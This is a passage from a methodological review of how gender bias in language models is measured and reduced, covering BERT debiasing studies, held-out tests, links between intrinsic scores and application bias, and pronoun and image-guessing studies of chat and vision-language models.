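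To control for the added text, Trhlik and colleagues trained two models. The first used text with a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that had a gender word, which made the text about 59% longer. The second used text with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The duplicates slowed language learning about as much as the swaps did but reduced bias only slightly, so the swaps reduced bias mainly through the changed gender words rather than the extra text. Four training seeds gave similar results.

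### Zari and first names

Webster and colleagues made a version of Zari by training the larger BERT from scratch on original sentences and copies with gendered words swapped. Their list of words to swap contained nouns such as "man" and "woman" but no first names. In Google PAIR's essay, Pearce reports that Zari gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both doctors and nurses, but links doctors with masculine names only slightly less strongly than BERT does.

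Webster and colleagues' own scores show the same contrast. The average number of words that differed by gender fell from 1.0 to 0.1 with nouns such as "the poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 with first names. Someone who tested only the nouns would have concluded that the gender associations were almost gone.

They also tried increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training so that it relies less on any single association. This method needs no list of gender words. In the larger BERT, it reduced the noun score from 1.0 to 0.0 and the name score from 3.4 to 0.7. In the larger ALBERT, it raised the noun score from 0.0 to 0.4 and the name score from 3.1 to 3.9, so a method that works in one model needs to be tested again in another.

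### Tuning on the jobs in the test

Hossain and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest reductions in bias. They searched news text for sentences that contained a gender word and one of the 60 jobs in their test, and added a copy of each with the gender word swapped. This gave 6,200 to 6,900 sentences for each type of gender word. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on these sentences for 200 passes, with a separate model for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for first names.

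The table again shows typical ratios between the more and the less probable gender, so 1.0 would mean equal odds for every job. The figures after tuning are averages over five training seeds.

| Gender words | BERT, smaller, before | After | BERT, larger, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" and "she" | 2.4 | 1.06 | 3.9 | 1.11 |
| "his" and "her" | 5.7 | 1.28 | 5.9 | 1.39 |
| First names | 2.6 | 1.36 | 3.5 | 1.08 |

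DistilBERT's ratios were 1.5, 4.2 and 1.5 before tuning and between 1.09 and 1.33 afterwards. Hossain and colleagues did not debias RoBERTa or ALBERT, again because of the vocabulary problem, so they have no post-debiasing figures for those models.

The test templates differed from the news sentences, so the models can't have reached these results by memorising the test. But every job and gender word in the test was also in the tuning text. The results show that 200 passes can almost equalise "he" and "she" for 60 chosen jobs, but not what happens with jobs outside the list, such as midwife or roofer, or whether the model tuned on "he" and "she" still links engineers with men's names.

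To check whether tuning had damaged the models, Hossain and colleagues trained them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was almost unchanged in most cases. The reported rise for one version of DistilBERT, from 90.5% to 98.1%, is probably a misprint, because the paper gives it a p-value of 0.033, which is high for so large a rise. The grammar pairs would be a better test of a model's ability to fill blanks, because classifying reviews doesn't require predicting words and the additional training can repair some of the damage.

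### Held-out tests of debiasing

A low score on the sentences that guided the debiasing is weak evidence that the debiasing worked. The model may have learned something specific to those words, as Zari did with nouns. The researcher may also have chosen the version that happened to score best. Webster and colleagues, for example, tried several dropout settings and reported the one with the lowest gender scores. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but the lowest score is partly due to luck, so a fair estimate requires new test sentences.

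Webster and colleagues also ran a held-out test in which they swapped only first names beginning with A to M, then tested names from N to Z as well. Each row shows the average number of words that differed by gender.

| Test items | No swapping | Replaced by a name of the same gender | Replaced by a name of the opposite gender | Replaced by a name of random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
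| Names N–Z, held out | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Nouns, held out | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacements, the score fell by 69% for the names in the tuning text but by only 20% for the held-out names. Webster and colleagues find the smaller drop encouraging, because the tuning text had no swapped examples with the held-out names. However, the drop for the tuned names greatly overstated the general effect.

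The other columns make the explanation less certain. Replacing names with others of the same gender reduced the A–M score from 3.9 to 2.5, although it did not balance men and women, so mixing up individual names evidently produced much of the improvement. Opposite-gender replacements should balance the text best, since the originals stay in it, but random replacements worked better. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show whether that difference is real.

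Held-out items can differ from the tuning text in several ways:

| What to hold out | Example | What a remaining difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Tune on 40 of the 60 jobs and test the other 20 | The tuning affected particular job names |
| Gender words | Tune on "he" and "she" and test first names | The tuning affected pronouns more than gender in general |
| Hidden word | Tune and test with a hidden pronoun, then hide the job | The model still predicts different jobs for men and women |
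| Topic | Tune on jobs and test looking after children against looking after a dog | Associations outside paid work remain |

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) goes further in testing debiased models on new topics. It debiases models only for gender and race but also scores them on religion, age, disability and other categories. Its example for gender is much narrower. In one sentence about a hospital, debiasing shrinks ALBERT's gap between "he" and "she" for a nurse and a doctor. These two jobs are a useful illustration but a poor test, because almost every debiasing study includes them.

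The tester should also check that the model still predicts "She" after "My sister is a nurse". If debiasing has made "He" and "She" equally probable there, the model can no longer use clear information in the text, even though its score for job stereotypes may be close to zero.

To keep the test fair, the researcher should set aside the held-out job items before tuning and use a separate set to choose the settings. The final test should compare three models: the original, one tuned on text with the gender words swapped, and one tuned on the same text without the swaps. If the two tuned models improve equally on the held-out items, the swaps did not cause the improvement.

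## What a score says about systems in use

Most systems built on BERT do something other than fill in blanks, such as sorting reviews or matching pronouns with names. A skewed score on a fill-in-the-blank test may be a warning that such a system treats men and women differently, but only a test of the system itself can show whether it does.

### Pronouns that refer to nobody

Kurita and colleagues ran such a test on a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They used GAP, the collection of Wikipedia passages that Bartl and colleagues later used for debiasing. For each passage, the program had to decide which of two named people a pronoun referred to, if either. To build the program, they fed BERT's embeddings of the pronoun and the two names into a small classifier, which they trained on 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns.

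| Pronoun | Actually refers to neither person | Average probability the program gave to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Female | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The program overestimated "neither" by 1.2 percentage points for male pronouns and by 4.1 for female ones. The difference between 11.5% and 13.9% was statistically significant (p = 0.007). A tool that used this program to collect facts about people from articles would probably miss slightly more of the facts about women.

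Kurita and colleagues attribute the gap to BERT because the training set was balanced between the sexes. But the passages about women may still be harder, for example because they contain longer sentences or more names. Running each passage twice, with the genders swapped the second time, would rule this out.

They also tested whether the gap correlated with their bias score. They sorted the vocabulary of the passages into 20 topics and scored the top 15 words of each topic in the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]", with "men" and "women" as targets. They then calculated a weighted total of the topic scores for each passage. The more strongly a passage's topics were associated with men, the more often the program labelled a female pronoun as referring to nobody, with a rank correlation of 0.207.

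This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value is about 4 in 100 billion. But it is weak, because the bias score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. With 1,000 passages, even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's introduction overstates the result by calling the two "highly correlated". The paper also gives no matching figure for male pronouns. If male pronouns were also harder to resolve in the same topics, the cause might be the topic (a match report full of players' names, for example) and not the pronoun's gender.

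### Film reviews with the gender changed

In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) made two versions of each of 25,000 film reviews, one with only male gender words and one with only female ones. A classifier rated both versions from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They defined the bias as the male version's rating minus the female version's, averaged over all the reviews.

They compared 63 classifiers, one for each combination of seven pretrained models (versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), three lists of gender words and three kinds of training reviews: unchanged, with the gender words removed, or balanced by including a male and a female version of every review. Fifty-seven classifiers had a significant bias, with 41 giving the higher average rating to the male version and 16 to the female version.

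The differences were very small. For the smaller BERT, trained on unchanged reviews and tested with a list of 17 word pairs, the male versions scored 0.0015 higher on average. If the ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of that size would move about 38 of the 25,000 reviews across the line between negative and positive. For the larger ALBERT, the difference was 0.0130, or about 325 reviews. As Jentzsch and Turan point out, a tiny average difference is easily statistically significant with so many reviews.

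They conclude that the bias came from the pretrained models, not the film reviews, because removing or balancing the gender words had little effect on its size. Their figures only partly support this. For the smaller RoBERTa, the male lead was between 0.0016 and 0.0020 with unchanged reviews, depending on the word list. Removing the gender words roughly halved it, and balancing the reviews removed almost all of it, leaving a difference of no more than 0.0002 in either direction. The larger BERT and the two ALBERT models had no such clear pattern.

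Jentzsch and Turan also found that changing the gender words shifted film ratings about twice as much in ALBERT as in BERT or RoBERTa. But ALBERT came closest to equal odds between "he" and "she" in Hossain and colleagues' test of 60 jobs, so anyone who chose it for that result would have ended up with the largest shift in film ratings. The comparison is rough, because one test concerns jobs and the other praise for films, and because less accurate classifiers tended to have larger shifts.

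### Do the scores predict bias in applications?

Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it tests the pretrained model and extrinsic if it tests the finished application. For an intrinsic score to be a useful forecast, models with higher scores should also produce applications with larger gaps between men and women.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias scores for the older, fixed word embeddings track bias in applications. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. After each change, they reran the embedding association test and measured the bias of an application that used the new embeddings.

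The applications were an English program that resolves pronouns, and detectors of hate speech in English and Spanish. The researchers looked for gaps in recall and precision. A detector has lower recall for women if it misses a larger share of the abuse aimed at them than of the abuse aimed at men, and lower precision if a larger share of its alarms about posts on women are false. Across hundreds of trained models, the correlation between bias scores and these gaps was moderately high in a handful of conditions, and absent or negative in most.

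One explanation is that the two measures covered different things. The embedding tests concerned career, family, maths, science and the arts, whereas the pronoun sentences were about farmers and nurses, and hate speech mostly isn't about jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronoun resolution, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even with an embedding score of zero, the pronoun program had a gap of around 0.1 in F1, so a zero score did not mean the application was unbiased.

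Earlier work had found a strong correlation between the intrinsic score and an application's bias when researchers calculated both on the same data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) calculated the intrinsic score on WinoBias sentences instead, and found that it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

A score therefore seems to predict an application's behavior best when the test sentences closely resemble the texts the application processes. A test with job titles is more relevant to a program that reads résumés than to a hate speech filter. But a tester who has enough of those texts to build a matching test can usually test the application directly, which is more informative.

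The most direct evidence on fill-in-the-blank scores comes from Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They adapted five models (two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and multilingual BERT) to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and measured the gap between the share of men and the share of women whose occupation each model got right.

| Measure of the pretrained model | Correlation with the gap |
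|---|---|
| Prior-corrected score | 0.47 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.35 |
| Embedding test with early-layer embeddings | −0.53 |
| Embedding test with sentence embeddings | −0.74 |
| Embedding test with the embedding of the word in its sentence | −0.80 |

The signs of the correlations are puzzling. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected negative correlations because the biography measure rises with bias. That makes sense only if the other measures fall as bias rises, but a higher CrowS-Pairs score normally means more bias. If all five measures rise with bias, the prior-corrected score is the only one whose correlation has the right sign.

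With only five models, though, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88, positive or negative, to be statistically significant, and none of these is. The 95% confidence interval for the prior-corrected score's correlation runs from about −0.70 to 0.96. The study therefore can't show whether fill-in-the-blank scores predict the gap. Sellam and colleagues' 25 published copies of BERT would allow a much better test, because with 25 models a correlation of 0.40 would be significant.

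A model's score on these tests is probably only loosely connected to the behaviour of systems built on it. A classifier trained to predict occupations from biographies in which most surgeons are men can learn that association regardless of what the pretrained model had learned. Further training can also weaken an association that isn't useful for the task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's intrinsic score can change while its downstream behaviour stays the same, and that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of context-dependent measurements.

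### Indicators and predictors

The usual reply is that a probe can show what a model has learned even if it can't predict what an application will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that the embedding test was first used to show that associations known from psychology also appear in word embeddings. Other researchers later used it to predict bias, though no one had validated it for that purpose. The results from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count against the later use but not the original one.

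If a model's odds of "he" against "she" are much higher for engineers than for nurses under many wordings, it has learned an association between gender and those jobs, even if a film classifier built on the same model is fair. A writing aid that inserts the most probable pronoun does the same task as the test, so the test measures its behavior directly. For a résumé screener, the score is only a reason to test the screener itself. The tester could give it the same résumés with the names and pronouns swapped and count how many decisions change.

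### Why a chat answer is not a masked-token probability

A chat model writes from left to right, so its choice of pronoun depends on what it has already written. If a user asks for a short story about a nurse, the model may write several sentences before it needs a pronoun. If it has already named the nurse Maria, the pronoun will almost certainly be "she", because the name has set the gender. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the tester writes everything except the blank, and the model predicts only that.

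Companies also train chat models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A reply that nurses can be of any gender may therefore reflect this later training more than the associations the model learned from its original training text. A model can also refuse to answer, or write out several steps of reasoning before answering.

The printed answer is usually a random draw, and the settings affect the odds. A common setting is the temperature, T, which changes the probability of each token i as follows:

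new P(i) = P(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j P(j)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token. If the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, a temperature of 0.3 raises "he" to about 79%. Counting pronouns in the output would then suggest a much stronger preference than the original probabilities do.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share and discards the rest. If that share is 95%, a model that gives "he", "she" and "they" a total of 97% cannot write "xe" at that point. A masked model would still give "xe" a small probability that the tester could measure.

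### Pronouns for 80 jobs in 22 models

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* gave 22 models openings such as "My friend is a doctor" for 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated jobs and recorded the pronouns in the text that followed. None of the models wrote a neopronoun unprompted, but this may be partly due to the sampling settings, which were a top-p of 95% and a temperature of 0.95.

Several models leaned towards women, unlike BERT in most of the older tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4, Zephyr and Vicuna also favoured "she", while Gemini 1.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral used "he" and "she" about equally. Most models rarely used "they" more than 10% of the time.

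These totals don't show whether a model follows job stereotypes. A model that used "he" for all 40 male-dominated jobs and "she" for all 40 female-dominated ones would have a balanced total. Claude's total is more informative because it leans so heavily toward "she". If every job contributed equally, using "she" for every female-dominated job would bring the total to only 50%, so Claude must have used "she" at least 44% of the time for the male-dominated jobs.

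The study's score for occupations has a similar limitation. It compares the pronouns for each job with an equal split among ten groups, "he", "she" and eight sets of neopronouns, and leaves out "they":

score = 1 − average over jobs of Σ_g (share of pronoun g − 1/10)²

A model that always wrote "she" would score 0.10, and so would a model that wrote "he" for every plumber and "she" for every nurse. A model that split every job evenly between "he" and "she" would score 0.60 and could score higher only by using neopronouns. The score therefore mixes the effects of a general preference for one pronoun, job stereotypes and the absence of neopronouns.

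The researchers suggest that attempts to reduce an earlier male bias have overcorrected in some models. This is plausible, but they did not compare the models before and after such training. The models are also at least a generation old.

### Direct answers and stories

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* compared two ways of questioning eight models, including GPT-5.1, about 12 occupations and 10 household activities. The researchers asked the models directly who most often does each task in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria. They also asked for scripts and other media about a person doing the task, without mentioning gender, and recorded whether the main character was a man or a woman. For comparison, they asked 695 people in the four countries the same direct question.

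| Source | Average male share |
|---|---|
| Direct answers, five general-purpose models | 44% |
| Main characters in media written by the same models | 66% |
| Characters in film and television, from earlier research | about 75% |

The models' direct answers correlated well with people's, at 0.81 on average. In the generated media, the male share was higher than in the survey for 19 of the 22 roles. For "cook", the male share was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the media, so a tester who saw only the direct answers would have predicted mostly women.

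The percentages for direct answers are approximate because they count "most often men" as 75% male. The researchers generated the media at a temperature of 0.3, which can turn a moderate preference into a large majority. But a low temperature increases the share of whichever gender is already ahead, so it can't explain why "cook" moved from mostly women to mostly men. The models may have followed the conventions of film, where protagonists are usually men, instead of their direct answers about who cooks.

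The shift towards men also varied with the language of the prompt. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not significant with English prompts. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, though Hausa had no such effect. One model, UlizaLlama3, shifted towards women, writing more female characters than its direct answers implied. Its developers had tuned this Swahili model on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

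Instructing the models not to default to a male protagonist helped only in part. Most of them then produced too many women relative to the survey, and the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.09.

### Neutral descriptions and male guesses

Models that process images can also give a neutral answer to one question and a skewed answer to another. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, made pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A human checker removed any picture with visible signs of gender. When the researchers asked four models to describe what the person was doing, three almost always wrote "the person" or something equally neutral. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male.

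The researchers then asked the models to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Occupation | Women in the job (US) | Pictures the models called male |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
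| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

Make-up artist was the only occupation that all four models usually called female. The guesses differ from employment figures much more than BERT's job associations did, but a forced choice exaggerates small preferences. A model that gives "male" a 51% probability for every picture can answer "male" every time. The question also lists "male" first, so reversing the order would be a useful check.

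Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked inside the models. They converted the internal numbers for each patch of a picture into a form comparable with word embeddings, then counted how many of the 20 nearest gender words were male and how many were female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned towards female words, but this collapsed before the final layer. No occupation leaned male inside the model but received mostly female guesses.

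A version of one model without instruction training already showed a milder form of this pattern, so later training seems to have strengthened it rather than created it. Clothing colour also had a large effect. A pink hat reduced the bias towards guessing "male" for construction workers by about half. The internal scores depend on the conversion into word embeddings, which is less reliable in early layers. However, in two experiments, changing the models' internal numbers also changed their guesses in the expected direction.

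The neutral descriptions were accurate, since the workers' gender wasn't visible. But a tester who used only the descriptions would miss a preference that matters when an application requires a choice, or when a search engine uses the model's internal numbers to rank pictures.

### Longer reasoning for unexpected pairs

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test by replacing reaction times with the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning. The figures below come from the September 2025 preprint.

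A prompt listed male names, female names, career words and family words. It then told the model to group men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and to sort one name into a group. In one example, a model used 64 reasoning tokens to assign "Steve" to career and 192 to assign the same name to family. Lee and Lai repeated this with 20 wordings and ten pairs of topics, including the three gender comparisons that Kurita et al. and Bao had tested with fill-in-the-blank sentences.

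Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens for the unexpected pairing in all three gender comparisons. The averages differed by at least 14 tokens for maths against arts and at least 6 for science against arts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for the stereotypical pairing, about 67 more in the career and maths tests and about 48 more in the science test.

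Lee and Lai attribute Claude's result to its safety training, and Claude discussed bias in 88% of its reasoning, against less than 4% for the other models. But they found that this discussion didn't readily explain the differences in length. A model may also write extra tokens because it is double-checking an odd instruction. The test measures how much text a model writes before it follows a rule, not the probability of "he" or "she", and it doesn't show that the model would treat a woman unfairly in a real decision.

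Step-by-step reasoning can also change how much bias a test finds. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings, but the effect varied by model and topic. A model's result in one mode may therefore not hold in the other.

As with BERT, it is unsettled whether short tests predict what chat models do. Lee and Lai cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models with stronger associations between words also tended to make more biased decisions. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* cites a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues that found no correlation between short artificial tests and more realistic uses in English. The two studies compared different tests with different tasks, so both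 results may be right.
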